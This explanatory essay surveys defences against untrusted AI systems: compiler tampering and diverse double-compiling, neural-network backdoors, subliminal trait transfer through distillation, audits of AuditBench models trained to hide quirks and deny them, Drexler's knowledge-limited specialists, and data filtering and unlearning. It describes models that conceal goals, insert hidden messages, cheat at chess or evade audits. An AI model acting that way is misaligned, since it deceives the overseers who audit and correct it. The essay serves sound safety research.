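Computers run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code that people read. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned that a compiler could add hidden behaviour to a program while compiling it. The compiler could also insert the same tampering whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The source code of both the program and the compiler would then be clean, so nobody could find the problem by reading it.

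The chess club's trusted base includes its compiler, so this would matter if an untrusted AI system had supplied it. David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defence that needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, it works as follows:

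1. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler, *X*. It should behave as the source code describes, although its machine code will differ from the suspect's because another compiler produced it.
2. The user compiles the same source code again, this time with *X*. The result is another compiler, *Y*.
3. The user compares *Y* with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

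If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and *X* both implement the same source code, so they translate any program into the same machine code, and *Y* is identical to the suspect. If the suspect contains something that the source code does not, *Y* lacks it and the two differ. The user can adopt *Y* in either case, without finding the tampering or working out what it does.

The second compiler can be slow or crude, but it must not contain the same tampering. If one AI system supplied both compilers, both could contain it. A compiler older than the untrusted system would be a safer choice. Compilation must also be repeatable, because a compiler that writes the current time into its output will never produce an exact match. The procedure shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If the source contains hidden behaviour, *Y* will contain it too, so somebody still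 has to read the source.

### Rewriting a program

People could also ask another tool to rewrite a suspect program, but the hidden behaviour will survive if the tool proves that the new version gives the same output as the old one on every input. Suppose a program should remove the minus sign from any negative number and leave other numbers alone, but it returns 0 for 48,611. If the tool rewrites this program in a clear style and proves the two versions equivalent, the new version must also return 0 for 48,611.

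Such a rewrite can still remove messages hidden in variable names. It can also remove file access or deliberate delays if the proof covers only inputs and outputs. Clearer code may make an odd exception easier to notice.

A new program can remove the hidden behaviour only if it differs from the old one somewhere. If people have a complete specification, they should ask for a proof that the new program meets it, without reference to the old program. In this example, the specification is that the output must never be negative and must equal either the input or the input with its sign reversed, so no program that returns 0 for 48,611 can meet it.

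Without a specification, people could use Barstad's idea of translating the program into a description and back, then try to prove that the two programs are equivalent. If the description leaves out the exception, the proof will fail, and an automatic solver can often supply an input on which the programs differ, in this case 48,611. People can then decide which program handles that input correctly. For a chess program they might not be able to decide, since good players often prefer different moves.

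### Looking for needless special cases

A simpler test for a program like Barstad's calculator is to look for parts it would work as well without. Barstad proposed using other checked programs to search for ways to make a program simpler and more general. A basic version of the search removes each special case in turn and reruns the tests. Unless the tests include 48,611, removing the exception for that number changes no results, so the search would flag the exception for removal.

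The same search would also flag special cases that a program needs. In the modern calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Between 1901 and 2099, the simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year gives the same results, because the only century year in that period, 2000, is a leap year. A search that used only test dates from those years would flag the century rule for deletion, even though the rule is correct. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to find out why each exception exists before removing it.

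Barstad's imaginary friend objected that hidden behaviour might be too subtle to locate in particular lines of code. For example, a chess program might contain thousands of numbers that determine how it values a position, and small changes to many of them could make it misjudge one kind of attack. Barstad agreed that this was an important concern and considered it an open question how far his methods could guarantee against it.

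### What works for large neural networks

None of these methods can yet guarantee that a large neural network is free of hidden behaviour. Self-correction would work on a network that multiplies numbers, because the user doesn't need to know how *P* works inside, but an ordinary program multiplies with less computation. For writing code or giving medical advice, nobody knows an equation that links the answer to one question with the answers to random others. The simple patterns in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* don't describe such tasks either. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether similar methods exist for broader kinds of pattern that are common in real data.

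Proofs of equivalence don't yet scale. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that automatic provers stall on networks with billions of parameters. Searching for special cases is also hard, because a network has no labelled exceptions to remove. The undetectability result further limits inspection, but its strongest form, in which the tester can read the whole model, covers only certain simple kinds of network.

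The tools that turn a trained network into a running program can insert hidden behaviour even if the network was clean. The survey recommends diverse double-compiling as one protection. This helps protect against tampering between the network people examined and the program they run, but it doesn't remove hidden behaviour already in the network.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered three ways to neutralise hidden behaviour in a model without detecting it. First, the buyer could require a proof that the supplier carried out the agreed training correctly, using random numbers that the supplier did not control. This suits a buyer who only needs computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the buyer also depends on the supplier's expertise, and producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. Second, the buyer could train the finished model a little further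 to try to disrupt anything hidden in it, but some hidden behaviour provably survives this. Third, the buyer could add random noise to every input. This can stop triggers that depend on small changes to an input if the buyer knows roughly how large the changes are. However, a supplier who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it, and enough noise to be safe may make the model useless.

More recently, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that a producer with less control over training cannot hide a trigger so thoroughly. The result applies to hidden behaviour that enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule behind it. Training on the attacker's examples produced a network that recognises the trigger, so the defender can run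 the same training procedure on other examples to produce another network that does. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attack and the reconstruction became more successful together as the number of examples grew. When it was hard to learn, neither did better than chance. But the defender still has to obtain the examples, and the theorem doesn't help find a rare trigger that has never gone off. It also doesn't apply to a producer who sets the model's parameters directly, controls the random numbers used in training, or designs the training inputs around the trigger.

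An untrusted AI system that hands over a finished network could have tampered with its parameters, the random numbers used in training, and the training data. People can keep control of the parameters and random numbers by running the training themselves and asking the system only for data, although a model can still pick up unwanted traits from data that looks harmless.

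## Training a trusted model on an untrusted model's outputs

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's responses, is one way to take only data from an untrusted system. If the teacher is untrusted and the student is trusted, the student may gain some of the teacher's ability and stay trusted. (Researchers also use distillation to make the removal of knowledge last, and Drexler gives the word a different meaning. The next section covers both.)

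### How a student learns from a teacher

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) aimed to transfer what a large, slow model (the teacher) had learned to a small, fast one (the student). They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as on the correct answers. For a photograph of a BMW, a teacher might give 98 per cent to "BMW", 1.8 per cent to "rubbish lorry" and 0.2 per cent to "carrot". The student can learn from these probabilities that a car looks more like a lorry than like a carrot, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

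Such small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. A model first gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ, then converts the scores into probabilities. They divided every score by a number *T*, called the temperature, before the conversion:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If the scores for the photograph are 6, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above, and a temperature of 4 gives 63, 23 and 14 per cent.

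Language models choose among tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss that compares the teacher's probabilities *p* with the student's probabilities *q*:

loss = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Suppose there are three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is about 1.00, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Storing a probability for every token takes a lot of memory, so Prasanna and colleagues kept the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position and treated the rest as a single extra token. People who can see only the teacher's text can train the student on the tokens the teacher wrote, but these carry less information than the probabilities.

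Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on a standard test. A smaller student network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. This is useful when the teacher is harmless, but it also means that a student can learn things that are not visible in its training examples.

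### Why the goals might stay behind

The case for distilling an untrusted teacher model into a trusted student is that the teacher's outputs convey its skills more readily than its hidden goals. A worked solution to a mathematics problem displays the skill that produced it, so the student can learn from each step. A hidden goal shows in the teacher's writing only when the teacher acts on it, and a teacher trying to pass inspection will rarely do so in answers to routine questions. People can also delete any response that looks malicious. The goal can then reach the student only through traces in ordinary responses that people and filters do not detect.

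Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found such traces and called the effect subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers in the requested format. They then trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. Afterwards it named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

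A similar effect occurred in a small network that classifies digits. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, and three more with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits through the first ten outputs. The student started with the same parameters as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It learned to classify digits without seeing any digits or labels in training.

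### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that makes it better at some task. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs, that step either improves the student at the same task or has no effect at this scale.

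A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why. Both start at 0. Suppose the model's preference for owls is 2*a* + *b*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the result, so training a teacher to prefer owls raises *a* twice as much as *b*, say to 0.2 and 0.1. The teacher's preference is now 0.5, and its number has also risen to 0.3. Training a student with the same starting parameters to write 0.3 raises both parameters equally, to 0.15 each. The student's preference for owls is then 0.45, although nobody trained it on anything about owls.

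A model from another family uses its parameters differently. If its preference for owls were *a* − *b*, learning to write 0.3 would leave the preference at 0. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect weaker transfer between families, but it covers only a small training step and does not predict the size of the effect.

Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, but did find transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two students on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student, from a different family, did so in only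 a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

### How far the effect reaches

Whether a trait passes to the student depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues compared ordinary training, which changes every parameter, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student given ordinary training named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named it 87 per cent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had concluded that the effect exists only because of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that ordinary training also passes on the preference when there are 500,000 lists. A set of responses that looks safe after one training run may therefore transmit a trait in another.

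Some experiments showed little transfer. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher to have a preference meaningfully affected the student in only one of four models, and the method failed to transfer a more complex bias, the view that AI is superior to humans.

Other complex traits do transfer, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed with students based on the same model as their teachers:

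- They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the teacher.
- They trained another teacher to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered such questions in French 23.5 per cent of the time, and never answered in French when the name was a man's.
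- They altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a game against a chess program. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model.

The French example is hidden behaviour with a trigger, and neither the trigger nor the response appeared in the student's data. Such behaviour does not always transfer. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, students with small adapters acquired the behaviour, but students whose parameters could all change did not. Prasanna and colleagues distilled a model with another kind of hidden trigger. The training data never activated the trigger, and it did not transfer to the student. Distillation may sometimes remove hidden behaviour, but it does not do so reliably.

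### Ordinary text, filters and paraphrasing

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the effect to ordinary text, which is more realistic training data than lists of random numbers. They instructed a teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and collected its answers to everyday requests. They deleted answers that mentioned the subject, using fixed rules and a language model that was told what to look for and flagged even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including students from other model families.

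Draganov and colleagues then tested 11 defences that clean the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every response. The attack still worked against all of them. It could also plant behaviour that a password triggers. The researchers recommend also inspecting the trained model, both by testing it and by examining its internals.

Later work suggests that much of the transfer between families came from faint traces of meaning that the filters had missed. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one in 200 of the released answers contained such a word. A newer judge, given the same instructions as the original, rejected about half of a sample of those answers and 2 per cent of a sample of the others. When this judge filtered a fresh set of answers, students named Catholicism about half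 as often. Better filters therefore help, but in this test they did not remove the preference.

Paraphrasing can pass on a trait of the model that does it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher only reworded existing text, and strict filters removed paraphrases that changed its meaning, but two of the five traits tested still passed strongly to the student. So an untrusted system would be a poor choice for paraphrasing another system's answers.

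### Teaching mathematics without the preference

In October 2026 Prasanna and colleagues tested whether a student model can learn a skill from a teacher model's outputs without also picking up the teacher's unwanted trait. They call this "distillation for capabilities". The student, Llama-3.3-70B, represented the trusted model. The teacher was a Qwen3 model that was better at mathematics. They instructed the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, as a stand-in for misalignment.

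The teacher wrote 16,000 responses, 60 per cent to everyday requests and 40 per cent to problems from mathematical olympiads. Prasanna and colleagues included the everyday requests because mathematics alone transmitted little of the preference. They deleted responses that named the animal or used any of 20 related words, along with any that a language model flagged. They then trained the student and measured how often it named the animal as its favourite and how many new olympiad problems it solved. They used only test problems that the teacher could solve, to make any improvement easier to see.

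Ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy from 40 to 77 per cent. About 15 per cent of that gain came from learning to write answers in the required format. The student also named the teacher's animal 34 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent, although the two models belong to different families. Prasanna and colleagues then looked for changes to the procedure that would reduce the preference without losing the improvement in mathematics.

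| Method | Names the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1% | 40% |
| Ordinary distillation | 34% | 77% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Paraphrase the responses in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Paraphrase whole responses | 5% | 53% |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times each | 2% | no loss |

The trusted model did the rewording in all three kinds of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing the prompts left the teacher's solutions unchanged, so the student lost no mathematical ability but also kept most of the preference. Paraphrasing whole responses nearly eliminated the preference, but it also removed much of the mathematical benefit, because the weaker trusted model often shortened long solutions and lost some of the reasoning. Paraphrasing a few paragraphs at a time limited this loss. Replacing up to a fifth of the teacher's responses with the trusted model's own reduced both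 the preference and the student's mathematical ability.

Repeating a smaller set of examples worked better. Using 1,000 randomly chosen examples 16 times each takes as much training as using 16,000 once, but the preference fell from 34 to 2 per cent with no loss in mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student that sees the same text many times memorises its wording instead of picking up the faint pattern common to all the teacher's text. They are uncertain about this explanation and about whether the method would work on a more complex trait. A set of 1,000 responses is also small enough for people to read in full.

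Feng and colleagues' experiments partly support the method. Students with large adapters acquired much less of the preference from 10,000 number lists used 40 times than from 25,800 different lists used twice. But students with the smallest adapters acquired it strongly from 10,000 lists used three times. People who rely on repetition would therefore need to test it with the training settings they plan to use.

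### Why naming the trait helps

Another method, inoculation prompting, worked nearly as well as repetition. During training, the student receives an instruction such as "You love owls". The instruction already makes the student favour owls, so the student can learn to match the teacher's responses without building that preference into its parameters. Once the instruction is removed after training, little of the preference should remain.

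Prasanna and colleagues tried instructions that were increasingly close to the trait. One was meaningless Latin, another told the student that it loved animals in general, and another told it that it loved Hedwig, a fictional owl. General instructions did not suppress the preference well, but it fell as the instruction identified the animal more precisely. The student's mathematics hardly changed.

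People who use an untrusted teacher do not know whether it has a hidden goal, or what that goal is. If they knew exactly what was wrong with the teacher, they would have less need for this method. They could name a goal they suspect, but "You want power" might work no better against a particular hidden goal than "You love animals" worked against a preference for owls.

The experiment is also limited because naming an animal often is a mild, easily measured stand-in for misalignment. Prasanna and colleagues note that the student may have learned only that the word "owl" was prominent, not to value owls. A hidden goal that affects long plans might be easier or harder to pass to the student.

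### The double bind, premise by premise

Prasanna and colleagues' double bind would make distillation useful even when people cannot prevent such transfer. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A model below some level of ability cannot hide misalignment from a careful audit, and the student is below that level.
2. Distillation either passes the teacher's misalignment to the student or does not.
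3. If it does, an audit exposes the student. The student was benign before, so its misalignment is evidence about the teacher.
4. If it does not, the student gains some of the teacher's skill and remains benign, so people have a more capable model that they can trust.

The level of ability in premise 1 is unknown, and distillation raises the student's ability by design. A student that passes that level may still be benign, but people could no longer call it trusted because they could not tell whether it was benign.

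Premise 2 is logically true, but a student may inherit an altered version of a trait. In work by Prasanna and colleagues, one teacher model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Its student often described a tendency to be positive towards all AI safety researchers. An audit of the student would therefore identify roughly the right problem but get the details wrong.

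Premise 3 requires that distillation does not itself create signs of misalignment, and that auditors can recognise real signs of it. Premise 4 requires that the skill transfers. If neither the skill nor the misalignment transfers, the student is as trustworthy as before but no more useful.

The teacher escapes the double bind if its student becomes both misaligned and able to hide it. The student would then pass its audit, and people would mistake it for the harmless, more capable model of premise 4. Using it to monitor the teacher would be especially dangerous. People can make such a student less likely by choosing training data, such as simple everyday requests, that involves few of the skills needed to recognise and evade an audit.

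### Students that reveal what their teachers hide

Prasanna and colleagues tested premise 3 under artificial conditions, in what they call "distillation for incrimination". Their teachers came from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to have secret habits, called quirks, and to deny having them. One teacher subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another inserted hidden messages about AI welfare into data it wrote for training other models. All 14 teachers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and the student was Llama-3.3-70B without a quirk.

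The students trained on their teachers' responses to everyday requests. Prasanna and colleagues then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", and counted an answer as a confession if it described the quirk. They repeated the test with three different background instructions.

| Background instruction | Teachers that confessed, on average | Students that confessed, on average |
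|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a name and says nothing about goals | 4% | 16% |
| Says that it has a secret goal and should be open about it | 7% | 40% |
| Says that it has a goal and must state it in every answer | 22% | 65% |

The percentages are shares of answers, averaged over the 14 quirks. Each student's figure is its highest from 35 stages of training, which favours the students, but a similar advantage would raise the teachers' figures to only about 6, 10 and 26 per cent. For some quirks, the students confessed more often early in training and then less often. Prasanna and colleagues think that these students learned the quirk first and learned to deny it later.

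The students apparently did not work out most quirks from visible examples. Deleting every response that displayed a quirk did not significantly change the confession rates. One teacher became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, which a single reply cannot show. Its students trained only on single replies, yet under the strongest instruction more than 80 per cent of their answers described the quirk.

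Students' answers also helped an auditor that did not know the quirk. Prasanna and colleagues gave another language model three answers and asked it to identify the quirk. Under the strongest instruction, it found at least the right topic 78 per cent of the time from students' answers and 38 per cent from teachers' answers. With 50 answers, however, it described the exact quirk more often for teachers (62 per cent) than for students (49 per cent).

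The auditor also raised many false alarms. A student distilled from a teacher without a quirk seldom confessed to any of the 14 quirks, but the strongest instruction led it to invent another goal, usually that of keeping users engaged. Given 50 of the student's answers, the auditor correctly concluded that the student had no hidden behaviour only 18 per cent of the time. Premise 3 therefore requires an audit that separates inherited goals from invented ones, and a comparison with a benign teacher can help.

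### When the students revealed little

The method worked much less well with a smaller student. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same responses, confessed in 18 per cent of its answers under the strongest instruction, compared with 65 per cent for the larger student and 22 per cent for the teachers. This is a problem for the double bind, which relies on the student being weaker than the teacher, because a weak student may be too different from the teacher to inherit its secret, even if it is easy to audit.

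How often the students confessed also depended on how their teachers had learned to deny their quirks. The main experiment used teachers trained to imitate examples of denial. AuditBench also contains teachers trained with KTO, a method that learns from responses marked good or bad. Those teachers confessed in 0.3 per cent of answers, and their students in only 7 per cent. The KTO teachers may have largely lost the ability to describe their own quirks. Prasanna and colleagues think this more likely than that they passed on the habit of denial faster than knowledge of the quirk. When a tool translated the teachers' internal activity into words, the quirk appeared in its output 32 to 41 per cent of the time for the main teachers, and 5 to 6 per cent for those trained with KTO.

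Prasanna and colleagues propose a narrower version, distilling the untrusted model into an earlier version of itself, saved before reinforcement learning. This student shares the teacher's starting point and should be worse at recognising tests, an ability that tends to grow during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research notes that distillation also takes especially little compute when the student is the model that the teacher started from. But the earlier version of a leading model may already be able to evade an audit, in which case premise 1 fails.

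The two uses of distillation also call for opposite choices. To expose a teacher's misalignment, people want the student to inherit as much as possible, so they choose a student similar to the teacher and train it on the teacher's probabilities. To obtain a safe student, they want it to inherit only the skill, so they train it on repeated examples and, where possible, choose one from a different model family. People could train both students from the same teacher. If the student trained to inherit everything showed no misalignment, that would be some reassurance about the other, unless the first had learned to hide it or, as may have happened with KTO, had not learned about it.

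Nobody has tested the double bind itself. A test would need a teacher that evades audits by recognising them and planning around them, and Prasanna and colleagues know of no experimental model that does so reliably. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their quirks and need neither skill to do it. The results therefore show only that knowledge of a quirk can transfer faster than the habit of denying it.

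Prasanna and colleagues also did not study reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They expect the incrimination method to extend to models whose reasoning people can read. It could fail if a model encodes its reasoning or keeps it in a form people can't read, because the ability to hide a goal might then pass to the student without leaving any evidence. A teacher that could deliberately control the faint patterns in its text would be even harder to deal with, because it could put its goals into the responses used to train a helpful student and leave them out of the responses used for an audit.

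## Making a model that knows only one field

A student model may inherit its teacher's hidden goals, and people may be unable to tell. Drexler's 2015 method limits what a system knows rather than addressing its goals. An AI system with superhuman skill at designing aircraft would find it hard to act against people if it had never learned that people, governments or computer networks exist.

### Drexler's method

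Drexler assumes that people have an AI system that can improve AI systems. He writes this ability as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI does the work, the object AI is the system it rewrites, and the metric defines an improvement. If the metric is performance on a wide range of tasks, the result is a more intelligent system. Drexler instead uses a metric that rewards small size:

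Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

MDL stands for minimum description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of a system. The initial AI rewrites itself as the smallest system that can still pass a set of tests. Drexler calls this compression "intelligence distillation", though it doesn't involve a student model imitating a teacher model's answers.

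The tests determine what the small system has to contain. If they measured skill at chess, it would need to know chess. Drexler's tests come after a period of teaching, so the system needs only the ability to learn chess, or any other subject, once somebody teaches it. People then turn this nearly empty learner into specialists:

1. They give it general practice in learning, using material that they have selected.
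2. They make several copies and teach each one a single subject from a curriculum that they have audited. Drexler calls this control over what a system learns "knowledge metering".
3. They compress each specialist again, keeping only what its subject requires. This can remove even the ability to learn, which leaves a fixed problem-solver.
4. They save the specialist's state and return it to that state before every new task.

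The restarts matter because a specialist can infer things from its tasks. One that designs thousands of door handles, for example, could work out a good deal about human hands. If it starts each task from the same saved state, it cannot combine what it infers from different tasks. Where some memory would be useful, Drexler suggests keeping only finished results, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a compact standard form. He would also restrict each specialist to a fixed format for its input and output, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

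### Why plans about the outside world should drop out

A plan that is detailed enough to carry out contains facts that could have been otherwise, such as names, places and the words of a language. A system cannot deduce these from logic, however intelligent it is. Drexler gives the example of a learner with no information about languages, which cannot guess a dictionary of Chinese, English or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. Much of chemistry cannot be deduced either, because it depends on physical values such as the mass of the electron. General learning does not need any of these facts, as infants show when they learn whichever language they hear. A process that rewards every bit saved should therefore discard them and keep little beyond mathematics, logic and other formal subjects.

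This argument is much stronger for knowledge than for goals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vocabulary of 50,000 words takes up 40 bits per word. Deleting it saves two million bits and doesn't lower scores on tests that begin by teaching the words. A goal that fits in a 50-character sentence takes up only about 400 bits, so there is little pressure to remove it. A compact learner could keep a short, general goal and lack only the knowledge to pursue it. Safety would then depend on people continuing to withhold that knowledge.

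Drexler argues that compression can remove a hostile system's plan even if the system has built it into structures that the learner needs, where nobody could find it and cut it out. A superintelligent compressor can replace the whole structure with a new, smaller one that does the same job, and the plan disappears with the old structure. Wheeler's defence against tampered compilers has a similar advantage, since the user adopts a clean compiler without locating the tampering.

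### The assumption of a harmless start

Wheeler's user has a second compiler from somewhere else, but in Drexler's formula the initial AI is both the system being compressed and the system that does the compressing. If it is hostile, it could hide something in the small learner. People can measure the learner's size, but they generally cannot show that no smaller learner would pass the tests. If a learner of ten million bits could have been 1 per cent smaller, it has 100,000 spare bits, enough for 12,500 characters of text.

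Drexler avoids this by requiring that work start from an earlier, harmless version of the system. Developers would repeat its development from there, compressing the system at several points to limit what each version can pass on to the next. As he states it, the method therefore needs a system that people already consider harmless, and can't be used to extract a specialist from an untrusted one. They would also have to keep the system harmless while it improved itself to the level where it could build a superintelligent learner.

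Drexler acknowledges that knowledge metering is difficult because auditors must judge what a very capable learner could infer from a curriculum, as well as what it contains. The limits on what could be inferred are fairly clear for pure mathematics, but he thinks they may be extraordinarily hard to judge for informal writing about the world.

### Whether a language model can start empty

Drexler pointed out that the machine learning of 2015 already kept learning separate from knowledge. A short program described how a network learns, and the knowledge came later from the training data. The program that trains a language model is also short and contains almost no facts about the world, but it is a poor learner by human standards. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples only after training on an enormous range of text, and it stores this ability in the same parameters as its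 knowledge of history and cookery. Nobody has shown how to remove that knowledge while keeping the ability to learn.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that the strongest systems in any one field are now usually general ones. They built an artificial task to show one possible reason. The input is a string of bits, and the network must determine whether a certain set of 16 among 64 positions contains an odd number of ones. This is very hard to learn from examples. There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ possible sets, and a network that has found part of the right one gets no sign that it is close, because changing any one of the 16 bits reverses the answer.

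Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the same task together with four easier ones, each covering four of the 16 positions. Of these, 27 learned the hard task, most within 200 million examples. Each easy task was learnable because there are only 635,376 possible sets of four positions, and the network could then combine those four answers instead of 16 bits.

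If real skills depend on one another in this way, a curriculum that covers only one field may leave out the simpler skills that make the field learnable. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and do not know how common such strong effects are. They also give self-driving cars as a counterexample, since these do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. A human auditor could add the missing basic skills to a curriculum if somebody knew what they were.

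Most recent experiments instead train a broad model and try to keep one subject out of it. Unlike Drexler's curriculum, which lists what a system may learn, these methods specify only what to exclude, so they do not produce specialists. But they do show how precisely people can control what a large network knows.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to delete the subject from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help somebody make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The stronger version deleted every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the main training set. A milder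 version used a small classifier to return some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge made it hard to measure what a model does not know, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, whereas random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models in a format that did not show the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general abilities showed no clear loss.

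The ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still resisted much better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect that good training material would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing time.

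But a filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. People must therefore control what a specialist model reads while it works, as well as its training data. A developer can also make use of this ability by giving a filtered model access to a specialist library only when it works for approved users.

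Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost any text. If they are right, filtering will not remove a tendency to deceive, though it might remove facts that a deceptive system would need.

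A filter must also find nearly all of the relevant text. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may work out harmful information from harmless data, so even a perfect filter for harmful documents could fail. Stricter filters also delete more useful material. One classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

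### Making unlearning last

Training a new model for every forbidden subject is expensive, so researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from existing models, which is called unlearning. In most methods, developers train the finished model a little further so that it performs badly on the chosen subject but normally on everything else. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Much unlearning only suppresses the capability, and a short period of further training often brings the knowledge back.

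Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They start with an ordinary unlearning method, which produces a model that behaves as if it lacks the unwanted knowledge but may still hold it in its parameters. They then copy this model, damage the copy by mixing random noise into its parameters, and train it to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy regains the abilities that those outputs display. The suppressed knowledge does not appear in the outputs, so the copy has little to rebuild it from.

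More noise destroys more of the old knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest, so developers can choose how much extra training to do for greater durability. In tests against other methods designed to resist relearning, this one held up better as the attacks grew stronger. It takes considerably more compute than ordinary unlearning, but a developer who already intends to distil a large model into a smaller one can unlearn first and get the benefit with little extra compute. Subliminal learning is a reason to test the student afterwards.

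### Confining a subject to removable parts

A third approach lets the model learn the forbidden subject, but only in a part of the network that people can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parameters each training example changes. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which determines how much each parameter changes. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the example. In a network with a general part and a virology part, a virology text might have a mask of 0 for the general part and 1 for the virology part, so that only the virology part learns from it. After training, people delete the virology part by setting its parameters to zero.

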